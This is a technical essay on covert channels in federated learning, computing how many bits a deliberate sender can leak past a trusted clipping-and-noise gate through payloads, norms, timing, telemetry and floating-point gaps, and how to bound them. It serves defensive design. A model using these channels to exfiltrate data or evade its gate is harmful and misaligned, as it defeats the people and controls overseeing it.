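# Covert channels in the metadata of clipped and noised model updates

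## How a model update is exported, and what travels with it

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held in many places, such as phones, hospitals or banks, without gathering the data centrally. Each participant trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the resulting change, called the model update. Updates can still reveal something about the data behind them, so many systems clip each update to a maximum magnitude and add random noise before releasing it. Clipping and noise limit the information that the numbers in the update can carry, but not the information in its metadata, such as whether and when a message arrived, its size, and how much training it reports. A participant could therefore try to use the metadata to send a hidden message.

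That worry is remote for a phone keyboard, but less so when an organization lets a system learn from confidential records inside an isolated network on the condition that only updates may leave.

### One round, step by step

*Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes the system Google built for Android phones, which is a good example of how updates are exported. A phone that is idle, charging and on an unmetered network checks in with a server. The server picks a few hundred phones and sends each one the current model and a plan that specifies which data to use, how to batch it and how many passes to make. Each phone then takes local steps, which are small corrections to the model computed from batches of its own examples. It sends back the result, and the server averages the results it receives and uses the average to update the shared model.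 The server drops phones that answer too late from the round, and abandons the round if too few answer in time.

In *DP-LAC* (Mehmood, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a participant *k* receives the weights W_t, finishes with the weights W_k, and sends the difference, Δ_k = W_k − W_t, as its update. The update is a list with one number per weight, or about 1.4 million numbers for Google's early next-word model for its keyboard.

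An update of three numbers, (2, 3, 6), is enough to show the next steps. Its norm, or Euclidean length, is the square root of 4 + 9 + 36, which is 7. If the clipping bound C, the largest norm allowed, is 3.5, the norm is twice the bound, so clipping halves every number. The result, (1, 1.5, 3), points in the same direction and has a norm of exactly 3.5. A shorter update such as (0.2, 0.3, 0.6), with norm 0.7, passes unchanged. The system then adds noise to each number, drawn separately from a bell curve with standard deviation zC, where z is the noise multiplier. With z = 1, draws of −2.1, 4.4 and 0.7 would turn the clipped update into (−1.1, 5.9, 3.7). Some systems also quantize the update, which means rounding each number to one of a few permitted values to save space. Rounding to whole numbers gives (−1, 6, 4), which is the payload of the outgoing message.

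Clipping replaces Δ with Δ · min(1, C/‖Δ‖). *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (2017) brought both steps into federated averaging, clipping each user's update and adding the noise to the average. Mehmood and colleagues call this method, DP-FedAvg, the de facto standard.

In DP-FedAvg, each participant clips its own update, which is fine as long as the participant is honest. If the participant is under suspicion, someone else has to do the clipping. It therefore helps to separate two roles: a sender, which trains and produces updates, and a gate, a trusted component that clips the updates, adds noise and releases them, and that the sender cannot alter. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (Takagi and Hasegawa, 2025) presents a system close to a gate. It aggregates updates and adds the noise inside a trusted execution environment, a walled-off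 part of a processor that can prove to outsiders which code it runs. One reason for this design is that when participants supply the noise themselves, corrupted participants can supply less of it.

Google's keyboard has since moved to a different arrangement, described in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026). Phones upload encrypted training data once, and trusted hardware on the server then runs the entire training loop. The phone no longer computes an update, which removes some, but not all, of the metadata. Researchers still study systems whose participants export updates. Mehmood and colleagues, for instance, simulated 1,000 participants fine-tuning language models of one and four billion parameters.

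### What an observer sees besides the payload

Metadata, here, is everything observable about an update other than the payload:

- its norm, if somebody reports it separately (engineers often set C from the distribution of participants' norms, so somebody has to collect them or a statistic of them);
- its presence, that is, whether a message came at all in a given slot, a slot being one scheduled opportunity to export;
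- the time at which it came;
- its length in bytes, which can vary once the system compresses updates;
- the number of local steps behind it;
- the number of training examples behind it, which federated averaging uses as a weight.

Operators collect this metadata for practical reasons, and engineers who need it will object to a proposal to delete it. Bonawitz and colleagues logged how often and how long training ran on each phone, how much memory it used and which errors occurred. On the server, they logged the timing of each phase and the volume of data sent in both directions. From these logs, they learned that some phones were training when they should not have been, and that far more participants were dropping out than they had expected.

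How much of the list a receiver can read depends on its position in the system. The operator of a plain server sees each individual message, with its noised vector, the device it came from, its arrival time and whatever fields it contains. Encryption in transit doesn't change this, because the server decrypts the messages.

Secure aggregation lets the server learn the sum of a group's updates without seeing any single update. Participants upload their updates under cryptographic masks, the server adds up the masked updates, and the participants then reveal just enough for the server to unmask the total. The server still knows who took part and when, because it exchanges several messages with every device. Receivers downstream of the server, such as other participants who download the next version of the model, see only the sum. They may see more in an asynchronous system. *Advances and Open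 Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) describes variants that apply each update to the model immediately, before any aggregation, so a receiver who compares successive versions can again observe individual updates.

Google's new design similarly leaves some information exposed. According to Daly and colleagues, the operator cannot read the uploads but can see which ones each training round uses. They list hiding this as future work.

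Someone on the same Wi-Fi, or a network provider, sees only traffic. *Fingerprinting Deep Learning Models via Network Traffic Patterns in Federated Learning* (2025) notes that encrypting the parameters leaves packet sizes, direction and the gaps between packets visible, and tries to identify the type of neural network from them. *FLARE* (2025) does this with encrypted Wi-Fi traffic. *FLINT* (2026) uses the physical-layer metadata of a 5G connection, without access to individual packets. *Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning for IoT* (2026) adds that the update schedule is also visible, and warns that a single transmission is easier to pick out on networks with little traffic. The type of network is not very sensitive information, but these studies are relevant because the eavesdropper had no help from anyone inside the system.

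### Lampson's note and the meaning of "covert"

The problem is much older than federated learning. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who gives confidential data to a service program written by someone the customer does not trust. The customer wants the program to do its job without being able to report back to its owner. Lampson listed ways it might do so anyway. The program could write to a file that its owner can read, or hide information in the bill, since the owner has to receive a copy. It could also vary its ratio of computing to input and output, so that another program on the same machine can detect the change in speed.

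Lampson sorted channels into storage channels, which one program can write and another can read; legitimate channels, such as a service's bill; and covert channels, which nobody intended for information transfer at all. Under this scheme, the exported update is a legitimate channel. Strictly, the reported norm and example count are too, because somebody wanted those fields filled in. Only timing, presence and length would count as covert.

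Later usage is wider. Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, follows the US Defense Department's criteria, under which a channel is covert if it lets a process transfer information in violation of the system's security policy. If the policy permits the sender to export only what the model learned, an example count chosen to encode a message violates it, even though the count is an official field. This wider sense is more useful here, so a covert channel is a path that a sender deliberately uses to carry information it was not meant to carry. A side channel is an observable by-product of a computation that reveals information whether or not anyone intends it. Running time can be either, depending on who controls it.

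Researchers have also passed covert messages through payloads, beginning with Costa, Pinelli and colleagues (2021) in *Covert Channel Attack to Federated Learning Systems*.

A channel's capacity is the largest average number of bits it can carry reliably per use. A yes-or-no signal that the receiver always reads correctly has a capacity of one bit. If the receiver misreads yes and no each with probability p, the capacity falls to 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). An error rate of 11% halves the capacity. At 40% the sender needs about 34 uses per bit, and at 49% about 3,500. Capacity reaches zero only at 50%, where the signal is no better than a coin toss. Lampson meant this when he remarked that a suitable encoding gets the information through however small the effect, provided there is one.

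Whether 3,500 uses per bit is safe depends on how many uses the sender gets. Daly and colleagues report that in Google's older system, no phone took part in more than 8 of the first 5,000 rounds of training one English-language model. An isolated system that exports an update every round would have had 5,000 uses over the same period.

The choices are still the remedies given in the 1973 note. The customer can dictate what goes into each channel, and the operating system enforces this, if necessary by slowing the program down or generating spurious disk activity. If the overhead is too high, the customer can accept some leakage and bound the channels' capacity.

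### Why a deliberate sender is the harder case

An accidental leak may be faint or reveal nothing of interest, and an eavesdropper can't change that. A deliberate sender can make its signal easier to read by exaggerating a difference, repeating it, and agreeing on its meaning with the receiver in advance. It can also choose a secret worth sending.

In *Differential Privacy Under Fire* (2011), Haeberlen, Pierce and Narayan showed that a query's running time can reveal private data even when noise is added to its answer. They studied PINQ and Airavat, two systems that let outsiders query private databases and add noise to the answers. The designers of both systems knew about covert channels and had partly addressed them. In the paper's example, a query always returns zero, but takes an hour if a certain John Doe has watched adult movies and less than a second if he has not. The answer does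 not depend on the data, but the running time reveals with certainty whether he has watched them. A simple time limit does not fix this, because a query can also leak information by finishing unusually early.

Measurements of ordinary behavior are a poor guide to what a channel can carry, because a bound has to hold for everything the sender could do. Clipping and noise give such a bound for the payload, since the gate applies them to whatever the sender submits, but by default it applies nothing comparable to the metadata.

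The usual privacy analysis also leaves out a sender who wants to get the data out. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023) compared the common threat models. It was a draft, which the US standards agency NIST replaced with a final version in March 2025. All of the models it compared treat the people whose data is at stake as trusted, on the ground that nobody has an incentive to harm their own privacy. That is reasonable for phone owners but not for a sender who is trying to leak the data.

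### What differential privacy covers

Differential privacy is the guarantee that clipping and noise exist to provide. In words, the distribution of a procedure's output changes little when one contributor's data changes, so nobody can infer much about that contributor from the output. Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning*, give the standard form. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one contributor, and any set S of possible outputs,

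Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Here M is the randomized procedure, ε limits how much the probabilities may differ, and δ is a small allowance for failure. The contributor may be a single training example or all of one user's data. Clipping caps how far one contributor can move the result, and the noise is proportional to that cap. Privacy loss adds up over repeated releases, so designers fix a total in advance, called the privacy budget, and each release uses part of it.

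The definition of differential privacy concerns only the output of the mechanism M, and the analyst decides what counts as output. *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020) describes the usual analysis as an idealized model in which only the intended output is observable. *A Framework for Differential Privacy Against Timing Attacks* (2024) makes the same point about deployed systems, which have side channels that the definition does not cover.

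*MammothDP* (2026) reports a timing attack on S-BDT, a method for training decision trees privately, at ε = 0.1. By checking whether training took longer than 2.64 seconds, the attacker detected the presence of a particular training point 29% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 0.2%. If the attacker had seen only the output, a guarantee of that strength (with δ negligible) would have capped the detection rate at e^0.1 times the false-alarm rate, or about 0.22%. The detection rate using timing was roughly 130 times that cap, even though the guarantee on the output still held.

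One response is to treat the metadata as part of the output that the privacy guarantee covers. *Securing Unbounded Differential Privacy Against Timing Attacks* (2025) uses a definition that requires the result and the running time to satisfy the differential privacy inequality jointly. A designer can do the same with a number that the sender reports, by bounding it, adding noise to it and counting it against the privacy budget, though this can use a large share of the budget. In one variant of Mehmood and colleagues' method, each participant reports its training loss along with its update, and protecting that number takes a third of the budget.

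## How many bits clipping and noise let through

Clipping and noise turn the payload into a weak signal on a noisy line, and information theory has a formula for how much such a line can carry. If an update has d numbers and a norm of at most C, and the gate adds Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation zC to each number, the payload carries at most

(d/2) · log₂(1 + 1/(d·z²)) bits per update.

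Clipping and noise let through less than 0.72/z² bits per update in the payload, however large d is. At z = 1, the payload of an update to a model with a million weights can therefore leak less than the answer to one yes-or-no question.

### From one number to a million

The receiver knows C and z, so it can divide everything it receives by zC without losing information. The noise on each number then has a standard deviation of 1, and the squared norm of the clipped update is at most 1/z². Neither value depends on C, so a tighter clipping bound does not reduce the limit on how many bits get through if the noise shrinks in proportion.

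In the simplest case, an update is a single number. The information the receiver gains is its uncertainty about the number it will receive, minus the uncertainty that would remain if it knew what the sender had sent. The remaining uncertainty comes only from the noise, and is ½ log₂(2πe) bits for a bell curve of variance 1. If the sender's number has an average square of P, the received number has a variance of at most 1 + P. A bell curve has the most uncertainty of any distribution with a given variance, so the uncertainty about the received number is at most ½ log₂(2πe(1 + P)) bits. The receiver therefore gains at most ½ log₂(1 + P) bits.

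With d numbers, the sender has to divide its total of 1/z² among them. The logarithm flattens as P grows, so an even split of 1/(d·z²) per number is best. Adding the d equal terms gives the formula above. *On the Capacity of Vector Gaussian Channels With Bounded Inputs* (Rassouli and Clerckx, 2014) states the same bound in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

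Because ln(1 + x) is less than x for all positive x, the total is always below 1/(2z²) nats, or about 0.72/z² bits. At z = 1, one number can carry 0.5 bits, three can carry 0.62, and a thousand can carry 0.721. A million can carry hardly more than a thousand, because a full-size update spread over a million numbers typically leaves a signal on each that is a thousandth the size of the noise.

The table gives the limit for a million coordinates. The third column shows the smallest number of updates that could reliably deliver a 128-bit encryption key. The last column shows the lowest error rate a receiver can achieve when it uses one update to decide between two equally likely messages. Two updates of norm at most C are at most 2C apart, which limits how low that error rate can go.

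| Noise multiplier z | Limit per update (bits) | Updates needed for a 128-bit key | Lowest error on one yes-or-no message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.18 | 710 | 31% |
| 1 | 0.72 | 178 | 16% |
| 0.5 | 2.9 | 45 | 2.3% |
| 0.1 | 72 | 2 | practically zero |

Halving the noise quadruples the limit, so lowering z to make the model more accurate can let through many more covert bits. At z = 0.01, the limit is about 7,200 bits per update.

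Counting on much slack in these figures would be unwise. Rassouli and Clerckx show that the true capacity approaches 1/(2z²) nats when 1/(d·z²) is small, as it is for any large model with reasonable noise. A sender would need elaborate coding over many updates to get close to that capacity, but a bound has to hold even against a sender that does.

*On the Capacity of the Peak Power Constrained Vector Gaussian Channel* (Dytso, Al and colleagues, 2018) shows that when d·z² is at least 1, the best possible sender gives every update the maximum norm and varies only the direction. For a model of 1.4 million weights, this condition holds for every z above about 0.0009. Varying the norm therefore doesn't let the sender get more bits through the payload, and is useful only if the receiver can read the norm somewhere else.

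### The limit for a whole run

A sender rarely has just one update. Privacy researchers keep track of repeated releases with zero-concentrated differential privacy, or zCDP, which has a single parameter, ρ. Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, define it through the Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For distributions with densities p and q, and a number α greater than 1, it is

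D_α(p‖q) = 1/(α − 1) · ln E[(p(Y)/q(Y))^α], with Y drawn from q.

The Rényi divergence D_α(p‖q) is zero when the distributions p and q are identical, and a larger α puts more weight on outputs that are much more likely under p than under q. A mechanism M satisfies ρ-zCDP if D_α(M(x)‖M(x′)) ≤ ρα for every α above 1 and every pair of datasets x and x′ that differ in one contributor's entry.

As α approaches 1, the divergence becomes the average logarithm of the ratio p/q, so the definition caps that average at ρ. The information an output carries about one contributor is also an average log ratio, between the output distribution for the contributor's actual data and the distribution averaged over everything the data might have been. It therefore can't exceed ρ nats, or 1.44ρ bits.

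For the Gaussian noise used here, Pillutla and colleagues give ρ = 1/(2z²), the same ceiling as before. The values of ρ add across updates, so T updates carry at most T/(2z²) nats. At z = 1, the limit for 5,000 updates is about 3,600 bits, or 450 bytes. That is far smaller than a medical archive, but enough for 28 encryption keys of 128 bits each.

Published values of ρ depend on which of two conventions for "differ in one entry" a paper uses. Pillutla and colleagues distinguish replacing an entry with a blank, which moves a clipped update by at most C, from replacing it with any other entry, which can move it by up to 2C. The second convention makes ρ four times as large for the same noise. The information limit holds with the smaller value, because it is enough to compare every possible update with a blank one.

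Daly and colleagues reported in September 2026 that Google had trained an English keyboard model with a ρ of 0.232. That caps the information about any one phone at 0.33 bits over all 5,000 rounds. The production model it was meant to improve on had a ρ of 0.641, which gives a cap of 0.92 bits.

These numbers are low because the noise is added to the sum of 6,500 contributions and no phone takes part in more than three rounds. Neither condition holds for an isolated system that exports every update itself. With fresh noise at Google's multiplier of 5.16 in each of 5,000 slots, its limit would be about 135 bits. That could be enough to leak a full encryption key, even though the same noise limits a phone to a third of a bit.

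The cap also applies to one contributor at a time. Bun and Steinke show that for k contributors acting together, ρ grows to k²ρ, because their updates can all push in the same direction. Ten coordinated phones in Google's run could convey up to 33 bits between them, compared with 3.3 bits if their separate limits were simply added. The limit grows in the same way when the guarantee protects single records and one sender holds many of them. With 1,000 related records and a ρ of 0.232 for each, the limit is 232,000 nats, which is too high to be useful. A gate avoids this by clipping the sender's whole update, so that the limit covers everything the update conveys, however many records the sender holds.

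### Recent bounds for training with clipped, noised gradients

*From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (Bourne and Allison, 2026) gives the same upper limit for DP-SGD, the standard method of private training, which clips the correction from each example and adds noise to their sum. The adversary sees every intermediate version of the model and knows every training record except one. The information the adversary gains about that record is at most a sum of one term per step. Each term depends only on the noise multiplier z and the sampling rate, which is the chance that the record takes part in the step, so the number of parameters and the clipping bound make no difference. If the record takes part in every step, each term is 1/(2z²) nats.

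The terms shrink fast at lower sampling rates. With z = 1 and a sampling rate of 2%, their formula gives about 0.0005 bits per step, assuming the adversary cannot tell which steps used the record. If it can, the limit is 2% of 0.72 bits, or 0.014 bits per step, about 30 times as much. So metadata can raise the payload's limit as well as carry messages of its own. The lower limit does not apply to Google's system, because its operator can see which uploads each round uses.

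Bourne and Allison mainly studied how accurately an attacker could reconstruct a training image. On a dataset of celebrity faces, they proved that even with a very loose privacy budget (ε = 16), the attacker's average error would be at least half that of someone who had never seen the model. They compared this leakage with a codebook that uses the same number of bits to identify the closest of a set of representative images, and found that each of the codebook's bits helped the attacker much more than a bit leaked by training. The error bound therefore offers no reassurance about a deliberate sender, which is still limited in how many bits it can send but, like the codebook, can use all of them for information that helps the attacker.

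### Rounding after the noise

If the gate quantizes the update after adding the noise, on a grid fixed in advance, the limit does not rise. The receiver could have rounded the numbers itself, and processing a noisy copy of a message cannot reveal more about the message than the copy already does. Bun and Steinke prove the corresponding property for ρ.

However, the position of the grid can affect the payload limit. Some quantizers stretch the grid to fit the largest number in the update and send that scale with the rounded values. If the gate computes the scale from the update before noise is added, the receiver gets one number without noise. A scale computed from the noised update doesn't affect the limit, because the receiver could compute it too.

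Rounding between clipping and noise is also risky, since it can push the norm back above C. Kalinin and Pagh (2026) report in *Dithered Gaussian Mechanism for Randomness-Efficient Differential Privacy* that rounding to the nearest multiple of h can add up to h√d/2 to the distance between two updates. With a million coordinates and a grid spacing of a thousandth of C, that is half of C. An update could then reach a norm of 1.5C, and the limit would be 2.25 times as high.

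### What has to be true

The payload limit is a theorem, but it describes a gate that meets four conditions:

- The gate draws the noise, and the sender cannot predict it. A sender that knew the noise beforehand could allow for it when choosing its update. Tests of the output may not expose a rigged noise source either: *GPM* (2025) presents a way to plant undetectable backdoors in differential privacy.
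- C, z and the message format do not depend on the update. If the gate adjusts C to the norms of recent updates, for instance, the receiver can learn something about those norms from C.
- The gate releases one message per slot. If it sends the same update twice with fresh noise, the receiver can average the two copies, and the ceiling doubles. Resending the identical noised message adds nothing to the payload. Google's system guards against this by refusing, after a crash, to restart training from any point before its last release.
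- The arithmetic is exact.

An engineer can check the first three by reading the gate's code. The fourth is false on every real computer.

### The gaps between floating-point numbers

Computers usually store a number in 64 bits, or about 16 significant digits, so the numbers they can represent are closer together near zero. In an example from *Are We There Yet?* (Jin, McMurtry and colleagues, 2021), somebody subtracts y, which is 0, 2,000 or 20,000, from an unknown number and gets 0.1234567890004. The value of y must be 0. If it were 2,000, the unknown number would be 2000.1234567890004, which the computer can't represent. The last few digits of the result reveal y even though the unknown number could have been anything.

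Mironov (2012), in *On Significance of the Least Significant Bits For Differential Privacy*, found that flaws in how computers generate noise defeat real privacy systems. He studied Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak than Gaussian noise. The textbook method for generating it takes the logarithm of a random number, and on a computer the results skip some representable values and repeat others. Adding the true answer to the noise shifts these gaps, so some outputs are possible under one answer and impossible under another. Differential privacy requires every output to be possible under both.

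In one test, the true answer was either 100 or 101, and the noise was on the scale of a million. The nominal ε was 0.000001, so the output should have revealed practically nothing, but in almost 40% of cases a single output ruled out one of the two answers. Mironov then used the flaw against PINQ, one of the query systems that Haeberlen and colleagues had attacked through timing. He recovered a database of 18,000 records with fewer than 1,000 queries, using a total privacy budget below 0.000001.

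Mironov had no help from anyone inside the system. He points out that the low-order digits of transmitted data are a well-known covert channel, and a sender that picks its update with the gaps in mind could presumably do better than he did. The capacity formula doesn't limit what such a sender could leak, because it describes noise without gaps.

Rounding the sum after adding the noise fixes the leak, provided the grid is coarse enough. Mironov's "snapping mechanism" does this with a grid about as coarse as the noise itself, and he proved that it loses almost no privacy. He also showed that the more obvious repair, rounding the noise before adding it, can make the leak worse. If two possible answers differ by less than the grid spacing, their outputs fall on two separate grids, and every output identifies the answer.

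In his paper, he also constructed a sum of about a billion numbers in which changing one of them by 1 changes the computed total by 129, because rounding errors accumulate. This matters for clipping because a gate has to add up a million squares to find an update's norm. It should sum them carefully and leave a small margin below C.

Jin and colleagues extended the attack to the Gaussian noise generators in NumPy, PyTorch and Go. They also attacked DP-SGD as implemented in Opacus, Facebook's library for private training. Their attacker tried to tell whether a batch of handwritten digits included one image with a different label from the rest, and succeeded up to 92.56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The attack worked better with more noise, because the gaps between floating-point numbers widen as the numbers get larger. It did not work when the extra image resembled the others,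 but a deliberate sender would be unlikely to choose such an image.

Opacus has since added a "secure mode", which Kalinin and Pagh regard as a heuristic without a formal guarantee. Other designers switched to whole-number noise, but Jin and colleagues found that the time it takes to generate this noise can reveal how large it is.

Kalinin and Pagh's method is the best fit for a gate. It is equivalent to adding Gaussian noise and rounding the result to a grid with a random offset, which can be public, but it draws the rounded value directly, so the vulnerable intermediate number never exists. The output is a rounded version of ideal Gaussian noise, so the limits on bits and on ρ carry over unchanged. A grid spacing equal to the noise's standard deviation raises the variance by only about 8%. On the two models they tried, training took 3% to 7% longer than with ordinary, insecure noise, while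 whole-number noise made it take roughly 45% and 320% longer. They note that timing attacks remain possible.

Their method does not yet work when many participants each supply a share of the noise, as some secure-aggregation systems require. Noise generation is also harder to get right in that setting than at a single trusted gate. Mironov considered fixed-point arithmetic, which spaces its numbers evenly, immune to his attack, but *Revisiting Continuous Noise Sampling for Multi-Party Differential Privacy* (2026) analyzes vulnerabilities in fixed-point noise generation that earlier protocols did not address.

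### Bits outside the payload

Even a gate with perfect arithmetic limits only the payload. The sender can transmit more through any choice that is visible outside it. If the receiver can distinguish k values of a field, sending time or message length, that choice can carry up to log₂ k bits per slot. Choosing whether to send an update can carry up to one bit, which exceeds the payload's limit of 0.72 bits at z = 1. A 32-bit field that reports the norm or the example count without noise can carry up to 32 bits, about 44 times that limit.

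## The size of an update below the clipping bound, and norm padding

Clipping doesn't change an update whose norm is at most C, so a sender can give its updates any norm from zero to C. Multiplying every number in an update by 0.8, for example, leaves its direction unchanged, and the model still learns, only a little more slowly. Whether the sender can convey extra bits by choosing the norm depends on whether anyone can observe the norm without noise.

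### When the noise already covers the norm

Suppose the gate adds noise to every update before anyone else sees it. The receiver can compute the norm of what arrives, but nearly all of that norm comes from the noise. With a million coordinates and z = 1, the noise has a squared norm of about 1,000,000 C², with a standard deviation of about 1,400 C² across updates. The update adds at most C² on average. A receiver that used only the total norm would need roughly 11 million updates to learn one bit.

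A receiver that knows the update's direction in advance can recover the norm much more accurately. It measures the noised vector's component in that direction, which equals the update's norm plus noise of standard deviation zC. The signal-to-noise ratio is then at most 1/z², however many coordinates there are. A quantity between 0 and C has a variance of at most C²/4, so at z = 1 the norm can carry at most ½ log₂(1 + ¼), or about 0.16 bits.

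Those 0.16 bits are included in the payload's limit of 0.72 bits, so padding every update to the same norm would not lower the limit for a gate of this kind. Padding could even increase accidental leakage. If an honest sender's updates have norms around C/10, they use about a hundredth of the limit, and padding them to C lets them use all of it. Bu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Clipping*, count the same effect as an advantage because more of the training signal gets through the same noise.

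### Where the norm gets out

In many federated systems, participants send clipped updates without noise, and the server adds noise to the sum. The server's operator can then read each update exactly, including its norm. Padding the norm doesn't help, because the direction of an update with a million numbers can still carry millions of bits. Either the gate has to add noise before the update leaves, or the summing has to happen where the operator can't see the individual updates.

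The norm can also leak through telemetry, the measurements a system reports so that engineers can monitor it. If the receiver can distinguish 1,024 levels of the reported norm, each report carries 10 bits, about 14 times the payload's limit at z = 1. Sending a 128-bit encryption key then takes 13 updates instead of 178. Over 5,000 slots, the sender can transmit 50,000 bits, compared with about 3,600 through the payload.

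Range checks do little about this. With C = 1, the usual 32-bit number format has about 1.07 billion values between 0 and C, so a field restricted to that range can still carry about 30 bits. Rounding the report to 16 levels reduces this to 4 bits, but rounding alone can never bring it below the payload's limit, because even two levels carry one bit. Engineers choosing C also tend to want to log the pre-clipping norm, which can exceed C.

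Some quantizers send the norm as part of the message. *QSGD* (Alistarh, Grubic and colleagues, 2016) describes one designed to reduce traffic between processors that train a model together. It divides the magnitude of each number by the update's norm, then randomly rounds the result to one of the two nearest levels on an even grid from 0 to 1, with probabilities that make the rounded value correct on average. The first 32 bits of the message hold the norm, and the rest encode the signs and levels.

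On a grid of sevenths, the updates (2, 3, 6) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.6) both have the levels 2, 3 and 6. After clipping at 3.5, their messages differ only in the norm field, which holds 3.5 for the first and 0.7 for the second. As with other quantizer scales, this field adds no information beyond the noised update if the gate quantizes after adding the noise. If the gate quantizes first and adds noise only to the levels, it sends the exact norm.

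The simplest fix is to divide by C instead of the norm. No number in a clipped update exceeds C, so the grid always covers the update and the scale never changes. However, this rounds short updates more coarsely. For an update with a norm of C/10, the grid is ten times coarser than it would be when dividing by the norm.

### Clipping bounds that follow the norms

The clipping bound C is hard to set. If it is too high, the noise overwhelms the updates, and if it is too low, clipping removes much of the information in them. Update norms also change during training, so many systems adjust C as they go, and the adjusted values can reveal the norms they are based on.

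Keeping C secret would not help, because the noise is proportional to C. With a million coordinates, a receiver that knows z can estimate C from a single noised update to within about 0.07%. If a gate set C to the norm of the sender's previous update, within a tenfold range, the receiver could tell apart about 540 settings with an error rate of 0.3%, which is 9 bits per slot.

Andrew, Thakkar and colleagues (2019), in *Differentially Private Learning with Adaptive Clipping*, found a way to follow the norms while revealing much less about them. Their method steers C towards a chosen quantile of the norms, usually the median. Each participant sends one extra bit, which is 1 if its norm was at most C and 0 if it was higher. The server adds up the bits, adds noise, and divides by the expected number of participants to get an estimate b of the fraction below C. It then updates

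C ← C · exp(−0.2 · (b − γ)),

where γ is the target fraction, 0.5 for the median. If every update is too long, b is near 0 and C grows by about 10% per round. If every update fits, C shrinks by about 10%.

They recommend adding noise to the sum of the bits with a standard deviation of one-twentieth of the number of participants. With 100 participants, the standard deviation is 5, and the estimated fraction is within 0.1 of the true one about 95% of the time. The bits use some of the privacy budget, so the updates need more noise to compensate. At an overall z of 1, the noise multiplier for the updates becomes (1 − 1/(2 · 5)²)^(−½), or 1.005, so adaptive clipping adds only half a percent to the noise.

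A receiver that sees only C learns at most about 0.007 bits per round from one participant's report. But in the published algorithm, the server receives the bit without noise, so an operator who colludes with the sender gets a full bit per round. That is more than the payload would carry at z = 1 if the gate added noise to it.

The recommended noise is also unsuitable for an isolated system with a single sender. With one participant, one-twentieth of the number of participants is a standard deviation of 0.05, which hides almost nothing about a number that is either 0 or 1. In the privacy formula, 1 − 1/(2 · 0.05)² is negative, so no amount of noise on the update could compensate. Noise of 5 would protect the bit, but would typically multiply or divide C by as much as 2.7 in a single round, so the method needs many participants.

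Mehmood and colleagues avoid the problem almost entirely. In their 2026 method, each participant reports once, in the first round, which of 27 clipping bounds suits it best. The server adds noise to the tally and uses the most popular bound as the initial C. In each later round, it tests the model on public validation data and, if the loss (a measure of error) has fallen, multiplies C by the ratio of the new loss to the previous one. If the model has been trained only on noised updates, later values of C depend on the sender only through those updates and the noised tally, so they carry no additional bits.

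Even the first report is optional. In one comparison, every method started from C = 8, and the proposed method set the bound without collecting anything from participants. On SST-2, which tests whether film reviews are positive, it reached 84.4% accuracy at ε = 4, compared with 63.9% for a fixed C and 62.1% for the quantile method. Training without privacy reached 92.3%. This is a good result for a gate's designer, who can have an adaptive bound without reading any norms. However, the method's variant for cases without public data uses reported losses, which reintroduces a reporting channel.

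### How norms gave away who bought what

Norms can reveal private information even when nobody is trying to send it. Li, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Label Leakage and Protection in Two-party Split Learning*, studied two companies that train one network together. A media platform knows what its users watch, and an advertiser knows which of them bought its product. The platform runs the first layers of the network and sends the intermediate results to the advertiser, which runs the rest and compares the prediction for each user with whether that user bought the product. The advertiser never sends the purchase records themselves, but it returns a gradient for each user, a vector the platform uses to correct its layers.

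The gradient's norm is the size of the prediction error multiplied by a factor that doesn't depend on the purchase. Purchases are rare and hard to predict, so the errors are larger for buyers. If the model gives everyone a 10% chance of buying, its error is 0.9 for a buyer and 0.1 for anyone else, so a buyer's gradient norm is about nine times as large.

Li and colleagues tested this on advertising data from the company Criteo, at five points during the first 500 training steps. The platform followed the protocol and only looked at the lengths of the gradients it received. They scored the attack by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen buyer has a longer gradient than a randomly chosen non-buyer. The AUC was above 0.9 at all five points, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect attack.

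One of their defenses adds random noise to make the norms more equal, but the gradients' directions also reveal who the buyers are. The prediction error is negative for buyers and positive for everyone else, so the two groups' gradients point in roughly opposite directions. An attacker who knew one buyer's gradient could identify other buyers by comparing angles, and this attack had an AUC of 1. An attacker without that gradient could sort users into two groups by direction and assume that the smaller group contains the buyers. Li and colleagues therefore also developed Marvell, which chooses the shape of the noise to minimize what the best possible attacker could learn.

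These were un-noised gradients for single users, so the AUC is weak evidence about a noised update computed from thousands of records. The experiment is still a reason for caution about un-noised norms in telemetry. It also shows that norm padding needs noise on the direction, which a gate adds anyway.

### Exact normalization

The most thorough kind of norm padding is to stretch or shrink every update to norm C before adding noise:

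Δ → C · Δ/‖Δ‖.

With C = 3.5, the updates (2, 3, 6) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.6) both become (1, 1.5, 3), so they are indistinguishable downstream. Padding also removes the effect of the number of local steps on the norm. An all-zero update has no direction to keep, so the gate needs a rule for it, such as substituting a random direction.

Exact normalization also removes most of the reason for collecting norms. Bu and colleagues show that in ordinary gradient descent, once every gradient has the same norm, doubling C has the same effect as doubling the learning rate, which scales how far the model moves at each step. Engineers can then tune one setting instead of two, and they don't need a report of the norms to do it.

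The gate has to normalize the finished update. Most published methods, including the one by Bu and colleagues, normalize the gradient of each training example and then add the results. The sum of two normalized gradients can have any norm from 0, if they point in opposite directions, to 2, if they point the same way, so a sender that normalizes each example's gradient can still produce updates of many different sizes.

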